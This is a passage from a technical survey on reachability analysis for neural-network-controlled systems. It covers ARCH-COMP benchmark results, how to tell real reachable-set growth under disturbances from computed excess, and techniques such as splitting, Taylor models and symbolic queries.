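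JuliaReach verifies the benchmark when the initial velocity components lie within ±0.14 instead of ±0.28, so the nonlinear specification alone is not an obstacle. But the smaller initial set also excludes the fastest initial states, which raises the margin from 0.007 to 0.205. It is therefore unclear from this result how much of JuliaReach's difficulty came from the width of its reachable sets and how much from the small margin.

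Wang and colleagues used an easier version of the docking task in their 2023 comparison. The position coordinates started between 24 and 26, the initial velocity was fixed, and the margin was about 0.075. POLAR-Express, CORA and JuliaReach all verified it over 120 control steps, three times as many as in the competition. This shows that the tools can handle a long horizon and this kind of speed limit together, but it does not isolate the effect of the initial set, because the network was also smaller.

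Some tools also needed many cells on the double pendulum and TORA benchmarks. On the less robust double pendulum, CORA returned "unknown" after 5.6 seconds, while CROWN-Reach verified it with 225 cells in 67 seconds and JuliaReach with 72 cells in 825 seconds. For the ReLU controller on TORA, JuliaReach needed 240 cells and CROWN-Reach needed 12. JuliaReach's developers say the approximation error is "hard to tame".

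JuliaReach verified the other two TORA controllers without splitting, in just over a tenth of a second each. Those tests have a smaller initial set and half as many control steps, so the results do not show that ReLU networks are harder to analyze than smooth ones.

For the quadrotor, CartPole and docking benchmarks, at least one tool succeeded on a smaller initial set but not on the full one. This fits the earlier toy model of relaxation error, in which a large initial set was enough to make the computed set diverge. But shrinking the initial set also shrinks the true reachable set, and the quadrotor is the only one of the three benchmarks for which other tools confirm that the full initial set was safe.

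### When real uncertainty changes the verdict

VerticalCAS has no additive disturbance, but the pilot's response to the network's advice can vary. Each second, one of nine networks issues an advisory, such as "do not descend", and the pilot chooses an acceleration from a short list. The vertical distance from the other aircraft must be more than 100 feet at each of the next ten steps.

The original requirement covers every acceleration the pilot is allowed to choose. Because some tools cannot handle all the choices efficiently, the organizers also allow them to assume the pilot follows a fixed rule. Under one rule, the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration on the list. Under the other, called "worst", the pilot chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together.

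CORA and CROWN-Reach ran both versions and agree on every verdict. JuliaReach ran only the middle version, with the same results. A short calculation suggests why the verdicts change where they do. Suppose the network tells the pilot not to descend from the first step onward. The allowed accelerations are then 8.05, 9.39 and 10.73 feet per second squared, until the aircraft stops descending. Starting from the smallest initial separation, 129 feet, the closest approaches are:

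| Initial climb rate (ft/s) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | 108.8 ft, verified | 106.1 ft, verified |
| −22.5 | 102.8 ft, verified | 97.7 ft, falsified |
| −25.5 | 94.8 ft, falsified | 88.7 ft, falsified |
| −28.5 | 85.8 ft, falsified | 79.4 ft, falsified |

The distances depend on the assumed advisory, but the verdicts are the tools' own, and the calculation matches all eight.

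At −22.5 feet per second, whether the requirement is met depends on the pilot's choice of climb. The gentler climb brings the aircraft about 5 feet closer together, which is enough to cross the limit. CORA and CROWN-Reach both found concrete runs that violate the requirement, so no better method of enclosing sets could verify this case for every allowed pilot choice.

A "verified" result covers only one rule for making the pilot's choices, so it does not prove the original requirement. With up to three choices at each of ten steps, there can be as many as 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of choices. A run that violates the requirement under one rule does refute the original requirement, because the pilot is allowed to make those choices.

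Even the "worst" rule might miss the worst sequence of accelerations, because it picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest at the current step, and a different choice could lead the network to issue worse advice later. At −19.5 feet per second, the 106-foot separation makes this seem unlikely, but neither tool's result rules it out.

### The POLAR-Express comparison

In 2023, Wang and colleagues compared their own tool, POLAR-Express, with six others. They tuned the settings for each benchmark and reported the best result they could get. Since they knew their own tool best, the comparison may favour it. Their model of the loop has no disturbance term.

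The hardest benchmark was QUAD20, a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a network the same size as the competition's, with three hidden layers of 64 neurons:

| Tool | Outcome on QUAD20 |
|---|---|
| Verisig 2.0 | failed during the first step, after 5 hours |
| NNV | failed after one step |
| α,β-CROWN with Flow* | failed after three steps |
| JuliaReach | set exploded after 25 steps |
| CORA | computed sets missed some simulated runs |
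| RINO | stopped with a division-by-zero error |
| POLAR-Express | verified in 529 seconds |

CORA's failure differs in kind from the others because its set missed simulated runs and so was not an over-approximation. CORA's 2026 result for the competition's quadrotor comes from a later version, and CROWN-Reach gave the same verdict using a different method.

The comparison also shows how much it matters to analyze the network and the plant together. A deliberately simple baseline combined α,β-CROWN and Flow* to analyze the network and the plant separately. α,β-CROWN computed a range of network outputs, and Flow*, a Taylor-model tool, used that range to enclose the plant's motion. The same separation made the computed reachable set of the earlier toy loop blow up.

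The baseline reached a definite verdict in only two of 29 combinations of benchmark and network, while POLAR-Express did so in all 29. Wang and colleagues note that α,β-CROWN itself is quite efficient. However, the wide sets it passed on slowed the plant analysis in later steps, so losing the link between the state and the control input increased both runtime and set width.

CROWN-Reach builds on the same network verifier and also uses Flow*, but it combines the network's linear bounds with the plant's Taylor models symbolically. In 2026 it verified attitude control in 3.2 seconds. The 2023 baseline had returned "unknown" after 583 seconds on an attitude-control benchmark with a network of the same size. The 2026 server was much more powerful than the six-core computer used in 2023, which helps explain the difference in runtime, but faster hardware alone would not make the same enclosure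 tighter.

A tool can track how later states depend on initial ones and still fail if the calculation becomes too large. Like POLAR-Express, Verisig 2.0 tracks these dependencies with Taylor models. The two tools computed almost the same sets on the small benchmarks, but Verisig 2.0 could not finish a single step on QUAD20.

### What changed between 2019 and 2026

The first edition had a benchmark with a much larger disturbance. Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2019), in *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report*, describe five benchmarks, including one called Benchmark 7, where

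dx₁/dt = x₃³ − x₂ + w,

with w between −0.01 and 0.01. The system had to reach a target with a half-width of 0.032 within 2 seconds, or four control steps. Ignoring feedback, w could move x₁ by 0.02, or 63% of that half-width. The corresponding figure for Unicycle's position is 2.5%.

NNV ran out of memory on Benchmark 7, no matter how few control steps its developers specified. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues attribute this to over-approximation error, which made the plant analysis split the initial set repeatedly. Another tool, Sherlock, verified the benchmark in 41 seconds, so the true reachable set did reach the target despite the disturbance, and NNV failed because of how it computed the set.

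The second edition, described in *ARCH-COMP20 Category Report* (Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2020), kept cruise control, TORA and Unicycle, and added VerticalCAS, the pendulums and the airplane. It dropped Benchmark 7 and a cart-pole system whose controller could only push fully left or fully right. The 2019 description of TORA mentions a disturbance of ±0.01 that does not appear in the equations, and the 2020 description omits it. Unicycle was the only benchmark in the 2020 edition with an additive disturbance.

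The next edition used the same seven benchmarks. In Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2021), *ARCH-COMP21 Category Report*, the JuliaReach developers remark in passing that "most benchmark models are deterministic".

The Unicycle benchmark is useful for measuring progress because its disturbance, initial set and target are the same in the 2019 and 2026 reports. In 2019 only Sherlock verified it, in 329 seconds. In 2020 NNV's sets grew until the tool ran out of memory. By 2026 three tools could verify it in 11 seconds or less, though some of the speedup comes from better hardware.

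The results for **cruise control** changed even more. In 2020 the tool ReachNN* could not verify the original controller for even ten steps because the reachable set became "extremely large". Its developers replaced the controller with a network whose output changed more gradually, and verified that version in 529 seconds. In 2026 all four tools verified the benchmark, each in under four seconds. The benchmark had no disturbance in either year.

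Not all the progress comes from better tools, because the organizers also relaxed some of the specifications:

- The safe range for TORA's state variables grew from ±1 in 2019 to ±2 in 2020.
- The single pendulum's largest initial angle fell from 1.2 in 2020 to 1.175 in 2026. In 2020 the tool OVERT found a run that violated the specification in a discrete-time version.
- The allowed range for the less robust double pendulum grew from [−1, 1.7] in 2020 to [−1.7, 2] in 2026.
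- The airplane's allowed sideways movement doubled from ±0.5 in 2020 to ±1 in 2026, but the controller still violates the specification.

A change from "unknown" or "falsified" to "verified" therefore doesn't always mean that a tool's reachable sets have become tighter. The 2024 edition changed three more specifications and added two benchmarks, for a total of 12 (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024, *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*).

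The suite has stayed the same since then, which makes recent results easier to compare. CORA's 23 verdicts in 2026 are identical to those in Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*. Sasaki and colleagues say the results of the returning tools are essentially unchanged. The main improvement was in the speed of JuliaReach, which cut its time for the less robust double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14, and for TORA's ReLU controller from 232 seconds to 66. But the quadrotor and docking benchmarks remained "unknown", so faster computation had not solved excess width.

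### What the suite can say about disturbances

The competition provides good evidence that a computed set can explode without disturbances. If a tool returns "unknown" on a benchmark that has no disturbance, disturbances cannot be the cause.

But the suite provides almost no evidence about how reachable sets grow as disturbances get larger. Measuring this growth would require running the same loop with several values of ε, and the competition runs Unicycle with only one. That value is so small that a verifier could handle the disturbance poorly and still pass. None of the benchmarks adds sensor noise either.

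Some benchmarks leave out uncertainty that a real system would face. In the cruise-control benchmark, the lead car brakes with a fixed command of −2. A real driver could brake harder, release the brake or alternate between the two, and a proof for this benchmark does not cover any of these cases.

The CartPole specification requires the cart's position to stay within ±0.001 for 2 seconds. No controller could guarantee this if an unknown disturbance could shift the position by more than 0.001 in either direction during a control period, because the latest disturbance arrives after the controller has acted. A proof for the disturbance-free model therefore would not show that the real cart meets the specification.

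The ranking of the tools could also change. If a disturbance can change at every step, each step adds new variables to a Taylor model, and the tool has to either keep them or move their effects into the remainder. Zonotope tools would need longer lists of generators or more order reduction.

The competition also reports verdicts and plots instead of tables of widths. A verdict shows whether the computed set meets the specification, but not by what margin. Two tools can both verify a benchmark even if one computes a set twice as wide as the other, and a small disturbance might then make verification fail only for the tool with the wider set. The 2026 results don't show which verified benchmarks are that close to failing.

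## How to tell real growth from computed excess

When a computed reachable set leaves the safe region, a concrete run that goes nearly as far shows that the growth is real, while a second valid enclosure that is much narrower shows that much of it was excess. The true width always lies between the farthest known run and the narrowest valid enclosure. Several other tests take less work, but they only suggest a cause.

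### Removing one source of uncertainty

The quickest test is to repeat the analysis with ε = 0. If the set still explodes, as in the unsolved ARCH-COMP benchmarks, a disturbance isn't needed to explain it. But the growth may still be real. In the one-variable loop with a = 1.2, the undisturbed half-width grows from 0.1 to 910 in 50 steps, and the loop can reach every state in the final set.

An explosion that disappears at ε = 0 may still be computed excess, because the disturbance may only have made the set wide enough for relaxation error to dominate. In the earlier toy model of runaway growth, with a = 0.8, c = 1 and r₀ = 0.05, the computed set shrinks to a point at ε = 0 and diverges at ε = 0.05, although the true half-width never exceeds 0.25. Setting ε = 0 can also remove order-reduction error, because a zonotope tool may then have so few generators that it never reduces them.

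The complementary test keeps the disturbance and starts from a single initial state. It isolates the width due to the disturbance, and that width again includes both real growth and excess.

In a nonlinear loop, the result depends on the chosen state. For x(k+1) = x(k)² + w(k) with ε = 0.1, the true width after two steps is 0.21 from x = 0, 0.30 from x = 0.5 and 0.60 from x = 1. Several states are therefore worth trying, including corners of the initial set. Starting from a single state also gives the network a very small input range at first, so the relaxation error starts near zero and may stay small throughout. A narrow result from one state therefore does not show that the tool is accurate on the full initial set.

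### Refining the computation

Another test is to keep the loop, the initial set and ε fixed and make the computation more precise, for example with more generators, a higher Taylor order or smaller time steps. The true reachable set stays the same, so any width that disappears was excess.

If the width stops shrinking, the remaining width may still be excess from a part of the computation that the refinement did not change. For example, extra generators cannot help a tool that bounds the earlier plant 1.2x and its controller u = −0.5x separately, because an interval already describes a one-dimensional set exactly. To remove this excess, the tool has to account for how u depends on x.

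Some refinements make the result worse. In the running example, smaller time steps make a boxing tool put a new box around the set more often, so the computed set grows faster.

A refinement can also change the system under analysis. In their paper on interval reachability, Jafarpour and colleagues computed sets for a noise-free quadrotor with a neural controller using a Runge–Kutta integrator, Euler steps of 0.01 seconds, and Euler steps of 0.1 seconds, which match the control period. Euler's method replaces the differential equation with a step-by-step approximation. If two step sizes give different widths, the approximation may cause part of the difference, so the narrower set does not prove that the wider one contained excess.

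### Bounding the true set from below

For a linear loop, the sign rule gives the worst disturbance sequence directly. For a nonlinear one, an analyst can search for a bad sequence by repeating three steps:

1. Simulate a run and choose a direction in which to push the final state.
2. Compute how the final state responds to a small change in each disturbance component.
3. Move each component to the end of its range that pushes the state farther, and simulate again.

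Any run found this way is real, as long as the simulation is accurate enough. But the search can get stuck, and a failed search doesn't prove safety. Restricting the search can also miss real growth. In the running example, searching only constant disturbances would miss three quarters of it.

*Convex Hulls of Reachable Sets* (2023) offers a more systematic approach for nonlinear systems with bounded disturbances, including neural feedback loops. It describes the reachable set's convex hull through the solutions of an ordinary differential equation, whereas computing the set directly would seem to require trying infinitely many disturbance signals. The hull is enough to measure growth because it has the same width as the set in every direction. The main result assumes smooth dynamics and smooth sets, which excludes ReLU networks, because they have kinks, and boxes, because they have corners.

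An inner approximation is a computed set that lies entirely inside the exact reachable set. For linear systems, Wetzlinger and colleagues compute one from the outer set, which their algorithm keeps within a chosen distance of the exact set. The algorithm takes a Minkowski difference, which keeps only the points that would stay in the outer set if shifted by that distance in any direction. Because the exact set is convex, all these points lie inside it.

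For example, if the outer interval is [−0.54, 0.54] and each end is at most 0.01 too far out, the exact interval contains [−0.53, 0.53]. With a safety limit of 0.5, that is enough to prove a violation. The full procedure works as follows:

- If the outer set is safe, the system is verified.
- If the inner set contains an unsafe state, the system is falsified.
- Otherwise, the algorithm reduces the allowed distance and tries again.

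Proving a violation takes more precision when the violation is small. In the running example with ε = 0.05, the true half-width exceeds the limit by only 0.002 at step 15, so the computation's error can be no larger than about 0.002. At step 20 the margin is 0.038, so a much coarser computation can prove the violation.

Like the 2006 zonotope algorithm, this method needs a constant matrix, so it rarely applies to a whole run of a neural loop. Inner approximations also exist for nonlinear systems. *Guaranteed approximations of arbitrarily quantified reachability problems* (2023) cites two methods from 2020, one by Goubault and Putot for control systems with disturbances and one by Kochdumper and Althoff for nonconvex sets.

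Some inner approximations contain only states that the system can reach under *every* allowed disturbance sequence. Such a set is a valid lower bound, but it may be far too small, because a single sequence is enough to cause a safety violation.

For some loops, an exact set can replace both bounds. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2022) computes exact reachable sets and gives a condition that holds if and only if the loop avoids the unsafe region. Subtracting the exact set from the set another tool computes for the same loop gives that tool's excess. However, simplifying the exact sets to keep them manageable can reintroduce excess.

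### Plotting width against the disturbance

In a linear loop, the disturbance's contribution to the true width is proportional to ε, so a plot of width against ε is a straight line. Relaxation error can bend it sharply. The toy model of runaway growth gives these half-widths after 15 steps:

| ε | True | Computed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.072 |
| 0.02 | 0.098 | 0.253 |
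| 0.03 | 0.146 | 1.89 |
| 0.04 | 0.195 | 909 |

The true half-width rises by about 0.048 per row, while the computed half-width rises almost 500-fold between the last two rows. Divergence is slow just above the threshold of 0.01, so a sweep over a short horizon can make the tool look more robust than it is.

A nonlinear plant can produce exactly the same curve through real growth, so a sharp bend does not prove that the growth is excess. For the loop x(k+1) = 0.8x(k) + x(k)|x(k)| + w(k), the "Computed" column gives the true half-widths. Simulating the loop from x = 0.05 with w = ε at every step distinguishes the two cases. The run follows the computed values exactly in the nonlinear loop, but follows the true values in the linear loop.

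A straight line doesn't rule out excess either. In the running example, boxing the set at every step also gives a straight line, but its slope at step 20 is 453 instead of 10.5. Wrapping multiplies the disturbance's computed effect by a large constant, so the line gets steeper but stays straight.

Width is better to plot than area. In a linear loop with two state variables and a single initial state, doubling the disturbance bound ε doubles every width but quadruples the area, so a plot of area against ε curves even if the tool is exact.

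### The tests on the running example

Suppose a tool encloses the reachable set in a box at every step, and an analyst wants to know why the result grows so quickly. The table gives the half-width at step 20 and the first step at which the set or run leaves the safe region, |xᵢ| ≤ 0.5.

| Test | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original boxed analysis | 17.0, step 6 | 35.1, step 4 | The set explodes |
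| Boxed, no disturbance | 12.4, step 7 | 12.4, step 7 | The disturbance is not needed |
| Boxed, starting at the origin | 4.5, step 12 | 22.6, step 6 | Initial uncertainty is not needed |
| Zonotope, no reduction | 0.117, never | 0.538, step 15 | Almost all the width was excess |
| Worst run | 0.117, never | 0.538, step 15 | The remaining width is real |

With ε = 0.01, the loop is safe and the reported violation is spurious. The second and third rows alone are not enough to show this, because they would look much the same if the loop were unstable.

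With ε = 0.05, both explanations are partly right. The next table compares the true half-width with two boxing schedules:

| Control step | True | Boxed every second step | Boxed every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.257 | 0.298 | 0.401 |
| 4 | 0.271 | 0.271 | 0.560 |
| 9 | 0.417 | 0.538 | 2.30 |
| 14 | 0.484 | 0.484 | 8.11 |
| 15 | 0.502 | 0.666 | 10.4 |

Boxing at every step gives a false alarm at step 4. Boxing every second step delays the false alarm to step 9, and the exact zonotope stays within the limit until step 15. After that, a tighter set computation cannot remove the alarm, because a real run leaves the safe region.

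If the loop only has to stay safe for ten steps, the analyst needs a better tool. If it has to stay safe for 20, the loop itself must change, or the analyst must justify a smaller disturbance set. The violation at step 15 is real, but about 95% of the computed width there is excess, since the boxed half-width is 10.4 and the true one is 0.502.

### Experiments with added disturbances

Everett and colleagues ran a simplified quadrotor model with and without noise. Its six state variables are three positions and three velocities, and its controller is a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. In the noisy case, they added process noise of up to ±0.005 to the rate of change of every state variable and sensor noise of up to ±0.001 to every measurement. Their tool, Reach-LP, took 0.11 seconds to compute boxes for 12 steps, or 1.2 seconds of flight. The boxes stayed small enough to be useful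 in both cases.

The noise was small compared with the initial uncertainty. When Jafarpour and colleagues rebuilt the noise-free case with the same network, they started positions within ±0.05 and velocities within ±0.01. Ignoring feedback, those ranges could put a position anywhere within ±0.062 after 1.2 seconds. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the process noise adds about ±0.009, or 15% as much. The experiment therefore shows that the method can handle small disturbances over a short horizon, but it provides little evidence about larger disturbances.

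When there is sensor noise, Reach-LP has to bound the network's output over every measurement the network might receive, so it widens the input range by the noise bound. The wider range accounts for real changes in the control input, but it can also loosen the relaxation. Everett and colleagues show the resulting sets only in plots, without separating these two effects or reporting the total increase in width.

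In their other 2023 paper, on interaction-aware analysis, Jafarpour and colleagues added disturbances to a line of vehicles in which a network steers the leader and the others follow. The disturbances could change each acceleration by up to ±0.001 for 1.5 seconds. Without feedback, this would move a vehicle by at most 0.0011, while the initial position uncertainty was ±0.025. For 50 vehicles (200 state variables), their faster method took 2.4 seconds and their more accurate one took 46 seconds.

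The same experiment includes runs of two other tools, POLAR and JuliaReach, without the disturbance or the limit on acceleration. POLAR still took 4,256 seconds for 50 vehicles, and JuliaReach failed with 20 or more. This is good evidence that the interval methods scale well, but it does not show how much the disturbance widened the sets.

*GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control* (Fang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares different computations under the same disturbance set. Its method plans a trajectory, a feedback controller and a "tube", a sequence of sets meant to contain every disturbed run. The controller is not a neural network, but one experiment uses a neural network to model the plant.

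The clearest result comes from a paper comparing its own method with immrax on a quadrotor moving in a plane. The area of the sets computed by immrax diverged after a few steps, while the paper's tubes remained bounded, even over 7,500 steps in a separate run. Because these tubes are also guaranteed to contain the true reachable set, the divergence in immrax must have been excess.

On a satellite model, tubes computed with zonotopes were 45% smaller than those computed with ellipsoids. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the Minkowski sum, which is exact for zonotopes but not for ellipsoids. This explanation is plausible, but each version of the method also optimizes its own controller, so the true reachable sets may differ too. A cleaner test would fix one controller and change only the shape of the sets.

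Accounting for linearization error made the satellite's tubes only 4% wider. For a learned model of a robot pushing a T-shaped block, it made the tubes 99% larger on average. Part of that increase was necessary rather than excess. Some simulated runs left the tubes that ignored this error, so those tubes were not valid enclosures.

None of these experiments varies the disturbance bound over several values. Fang and colleagues vary ε from 0.01 to 0.2, but ε is the half-width of the set on which they bound the linearization error. For the mildly nonlinear satellite, the bounds stayed close to the largest errors found in 10,000 random samples. For a 12-state quadrotor, the standard interval bound became very loose at ε = 0.2. These results support the claim that wide sets loosen the bounds, but they do not show how large a disturbance would make the sets that wide.

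Few papers seem to vary the disturbance systematically. *Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes* (2026) plots the area of a four-step reachable set against the scale of a Gaussian disturbance. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so this scale is not comparable to ε. Four steps also leave little time for errors to compound.

Everett and colleagues' quadrotor would be a good system to test with process noise of 0, 0.0025, 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02, to see whether the width grows steadily or suddenly jumps. Reporting the farthest run found at each value would help show how much of that growth is real.

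### Why random samples are a poor yardstick

Many papers judge a computed set by how closely it fits a cloud of simulated states, as Everett and colleagues did for the double integrator. They acknowledge that sampling can miss reachable states. With disturbances, sampling can miss most of the set.

In the running example with ε = 0.05, the true half-width approaches 0.598, but a thousand random runs would typically spread only about 0.21 in each direction. A tool that returned the exact bounding box would therefore have a relative-area error of about 7 when compared with those runs. With a million runs, the error would still be about 3.

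In loops that barely contract, the problem gets worse over longer horizons. In the one-variable loop with a = 1, starting from zero, the exact interval is about 2.7 times as wide as the range of 1,000 samples after 25 steps and 5.4 times as wide after 100. A reader might conclude that the tool was losing accuracy, even though it had made no error.

The double-integrator comparison is much less affected. It has no noise, so each run depends on only two uncertain numbers, and many samples can cover the initial set well. In the noisy quadrotor experiment, each run depends on six initial values, 72 process disturbances and 72 sensor errors. Random sampling is very unlikely to come close to the worst combination of all 150, so the gap between the samples and the boxes in those plots may include a lot of real reachable space.

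Sampling only the extreme values, −ε and ε, makes the cloud about 1.7 times as wide, but most contributions still cancel. The score can also favour an invalid method, because a box drawn tightly around the samples gets a perfect 0 even if it misses states the system can reach.

The scores can still rank valid tools on the same loop, because dividing every area by the same number does not change their order. To measure the excess itself, an analyst should replace the random cloud with worst-case runs, an inner approximation or the exact set.

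## What slows the growth, and what disturbances still prevent

Most methods for reducing excess width keep better track of how later states depend on the initial state. A disturbance that changes at every step makes this harder, because later states also depend on the whole disturbance sequence.

The table gives a rough idea of the difference for the running example. It lists the first step at which the computed set leaves the safe region, |xᵢ| ≤ 0.5.

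| Method | ε = 0 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New box at every step | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Same, initial set split into 256 cells | 19 | 11 | 5 |
| Same, infinitely many cells | never | 11 | 5 |
| New box every three steps | 136 | 25 | 7 |
| New box every five steps | never | never | 10 |
| Zonotope, no reduction | never | never | 15 |

The last row is exact, so its exit at step 15 is the real violation found earlier.

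### Splitting

Splitting divides the initial set into cells, analyzes each one separately, and takes the union of the results. Each cell starts narrow, so the network's relaxation is tighter and each new box adds less width.

Without a disturbance, only the computing budget limits how well splitting into cells works. The boxed half-width in the running example grows by a factor of 1.273 per step, so halving the width of the cells delays the exit by about 2.9 steps. Each halving multiplies the number of cells by four, because there are two state variables. With 12 state variables, halving every range once would take 4,096 cells.

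With ε = 0.01, the benefit of smaller cells runs out at step 11. The full disturbance acts on every cell at every step, however small the cell, and repeated boxing magnifies it as before. (An analysis that starts only at the origin lasts until step 12, but some other initial states lead closer to the edge of the safe region.) With ε = 0.05, even infinitely many cells gain only one step.

The problem can be worse in a nonlinear loop. In the earlier toy model of runaway growth, splitting the initial set can keep the computed set bounded only if ε is below 0.01, because above that threshold the computed set diverges even from a single initial state.

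The tool could also split the disturbance set, but a disturbance that can change at every step must be split again at every step. Two cells per step give 2ᵏ sequences after k steps, which is over a million for k = 20. In the running example, halving both disturbance components gives four cells per step. Combined with infinitely fine splitting of the initial set, this would delay the exit from step 11 to step 14 for ε = 0.01. Checking the 13 safe steps would take 4¹³ runs, about 67 million, for each initial cell.

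An unknown constant is much easier to split, because it behaves like one more initial state variable. Splitting its range in two doubles the number of runs only once, however long the horizon is.

A tool can also split the computed set again at later steps, which narrows the width that earlier disturbances added. The number of cells multiplies at each split unless the tool merges some of them, and merging them into a larger box brings back some of the excess.

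### Keeping the initial state in the formula

The polynomial in a Taylor model removes most of the dependency loss and wrapping that come from the initial set. The remainder is still a box, though, and each later linear map can inflate it.

POLAR-Express reduces this inflation inside the network with symbolic remainders. Wang and colleagues describe a procedure that works layer by layer:

1. The state of the calculation before a layer is p(x₀) + I, where p is a polynomial in the initial state x₀ and I is the remainder box.
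2. The tool applies the layer's weight matrix W and approximates the activation functions by polynomials. Their linear coefficients form a matrix Q.
3. The linear part would send the box I to QWI. Instead of enclosing this set in a new box, the tool stores I together with the matrix QW.
4. The error of the new polynomials, and the effect of I on their higher-order terms, form another box. The tool stores that one too.
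5. At each later layer, the tool multiplies every stored matrix by that layer's own QW.
6. After the last layer, it applies each accumulated matrix to its box, encloses the results in intervals and adds them up.

Suppose the linear parts of two layers each rotate a pair of values by 45°, and the remainder has half-width 1. Enclosing the remainder in an axis-aligned box after each layer increases the half-width to √2 and then to 2. Multiplying the matrices first gives a single 90° rotation, which leaves the half-width at 1.

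However, the method's running time grows with the square of the number of layers instead of in proportion to it. The method also helps only with the linear part, because the tool still uses intervals for the higher-order terms.

POLAR-Express also reduces the relaxation error itself for ReLU neurons. It approximates them with Bernstein polynomials, which never fall below a convex function such as the ReLU. The largest error is at the kink, so the tool finds it by evaluating the polynomial at zero. For an input range of [−r, r], a straight line gives a gap of r/2, a quadratic r/4 and a fourth-order polynomial 3r/16. Raising the order shrinks the gap, but the gap still grows in proportion to the width of the input range. On one benchmark with a network of three 100-neuron layers, the new method gave tighter sets than the tool's predecessor and cut the runtime from 7.1 to 1.8 seconds.

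Wang and colleagues note that, without noise or disturbances, the initial state and the time uniquely determine the current state. This is why a polynomial in those variables can describe the loop so well. With a new disturbance at every step, the current state also depends on w(0), w(1) and so on, and the tool can handle this in three ways.

A method that expresses the state as a polynomial in the initial state can add the disturbances as new variables. For a system with 12 state variables, a cubic polynomial in the initial state has up to 455 terms. If each of 50 steps adds 12 disturbance components, the cubic polynomial for each state variable has 612 variables and up to 38.6 million terms.

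The tool can put the disturbances in the remainder, which keeps the polynomial small. But if it boxes the remainder at every step, the disturbances' share grows as it did under splitting. In the running example, this method gives exactly the same widths as splitting the initial set into infinitely many cells, so the computed set leaves the safe region at step 11 for ε = 0.01.

One compromise keeps the full polynomial in the initial state but only linear terms for the disturbances. The example then has up to 455 + 600 = 1,055 terms, and only the products that involve disturbances go into the remainder. Symbolic remainders can do this if the tool carries them from one control step to the next, since a box stored with a matrix is a zonotope. POLAR-Express's network procedure does not carry them over, because it turns its stored boxes into one interval at the end of each pass through the network.

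Polynomial zonotopes allow the same compromise, using powers and products of the initial set's factors and plain generators for the disturbances. Wang and colleagues do not count polynomial zonotopes as functional methods, because the factors are not the initial state variables. But a tool that keeps the initial set's factors labelled can still use the relations between them. Either way, the list of disturbance generators grows until the tool applies order reduction.

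### Bounding several steps at once

A tool can also compute a new box around the reachable set less often. A symbolic query chains several copies of the loop's equations together and computes a box only at the end.

In the running example, one new box widens the set by a factor of at most √2, while m steps of the loop shrink it by a factor of 0.9ᵐ. For m = 3 the product is 1.031, so the computed set still grows, though slowly. For m = 5 it is 0.835, and the set levels off. The set levels off for any stable linear loop once m is large enough, but a loop that contracts slowly may need a long query.

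The number of steps between new boxes matters more when there are disturbances. With a new box every three steps, the computed set stays safe for 135 steps without disturbance and for 24 steps with ε = 0.01.

*Polyhedral Enclosures* handles disturbances in a two-step symbolic query by adding one error variable per step to the mixed-integer program. Each variable can take any value in the disturbance set. This takes much less computation than adding variables to a polynomial, because each error variable appears linearly and needs no yes-or-no choice. But the box at the end of the query loses the relations between coordinates that those disturbances created.

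The paper tested this on a discrete-time version of the Unicycle benchmark, with its disturbance of ±0.0001. Five queries of ten steps each covered the horizon. The paper's algorithm, OvertPoly, verified the benchmark in 3,941 seconds, compared with 16,348 for an older tool, OVERTVerify, but its final set had 59% more volume, equivalent to about 12% more width in each of the four dimensions.

In the same test, a discrete-time implementation of CORA crashed. But CORA verified the continuous-time benchmark in 8 seconds in the 2026 competition, so handling this disturbance does not require an hour of computation. Much of that hour probably went into solving ten connected copies of the network and the plant.

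Computation time rises quickly as queries cover more steps. On an attitude-control problem with six state variables, OVERTVerify exceeded a three-hour limit at a depth of three steps. OvertPoly stayed below that limit even at 20 steps, but by then its sets were several orders of magnitude larger than OVERTVerify's.

*TTT* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2024) chooses the length of its symbolic queries automatically instead of using a hand-tuned schedule. The algorithm first computes queries of one step, two steps, three steps and so on, all from the initial set. After each query, it estimates whether it can run a longer one and still finish the horizon within its time budget. When it cannot, it covers the remaining steps in jumps of about the longest length it has completed.

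For example, suppose the horizon is 20 steps and the search reaches a depth of six. The remaining 14 steps require three jumps, and the algorithm makes them five, five and four steps long to avoid a very short last jump. Searching from the initial set also keeps the early sets tight, which matters because small early errors compound.

The table shows the results for two neural controllers of a car. The ratios compare the computed boxes with the smallest boxes around a million simulated states, summed over the whole horizon.

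| Controller | Schedule | Volume ratio | Width ratio | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 neurons | one step at a time | 37.7 | 1.88 | 10.3 |
| 100 neurons | hand-tuned | 4.90 | 1.31 | 400 |
| 100 neurons | automatic | 3.89 | 1.28 | 117 |
| 200 neurons | one step at a time | 37.9 | 1.85 | 11.1 |
| 200 neurons | hand-tuned | 5.29 | 1.30 | 378 |
| 200 neurons | automatic | 4.43 | 1.29 | 131 |

The automatic schedule took 65–71% less time than the hand-tuned one, with slightly less error. On a pendulum and on TORA, it took 21% and 24% less time for about the same error. One-step analysis was less accurate but still about ten times as fast.

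Sidrane and Tumova assume that the time a query takes is proportional to its length, but in the worst case the time grows exponentially. The algorithm can therefore exceed its time budget, and a larger budget does not guarantee tighter sets. Their model of the loop has no disturbance. Adding one would not invalidate the schedule, but it would widen the sets, which would probably make each query slower and force the algorithm to start jumping earlier.

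**Bounding every step from the start.** The most thorough version computes no intermediate boxes. Entesari and Fazlyab (2022), in *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes*, do this for linear plants with ReLU controllers. They first rewrite the whole loop as one ordinary network. The plant needs the state as well as the control input, so they pass the state through the network's layers using the identity x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). With a single network, there is no need to add separate enclosures of the plant and the controller, which would lose the dependency between them.

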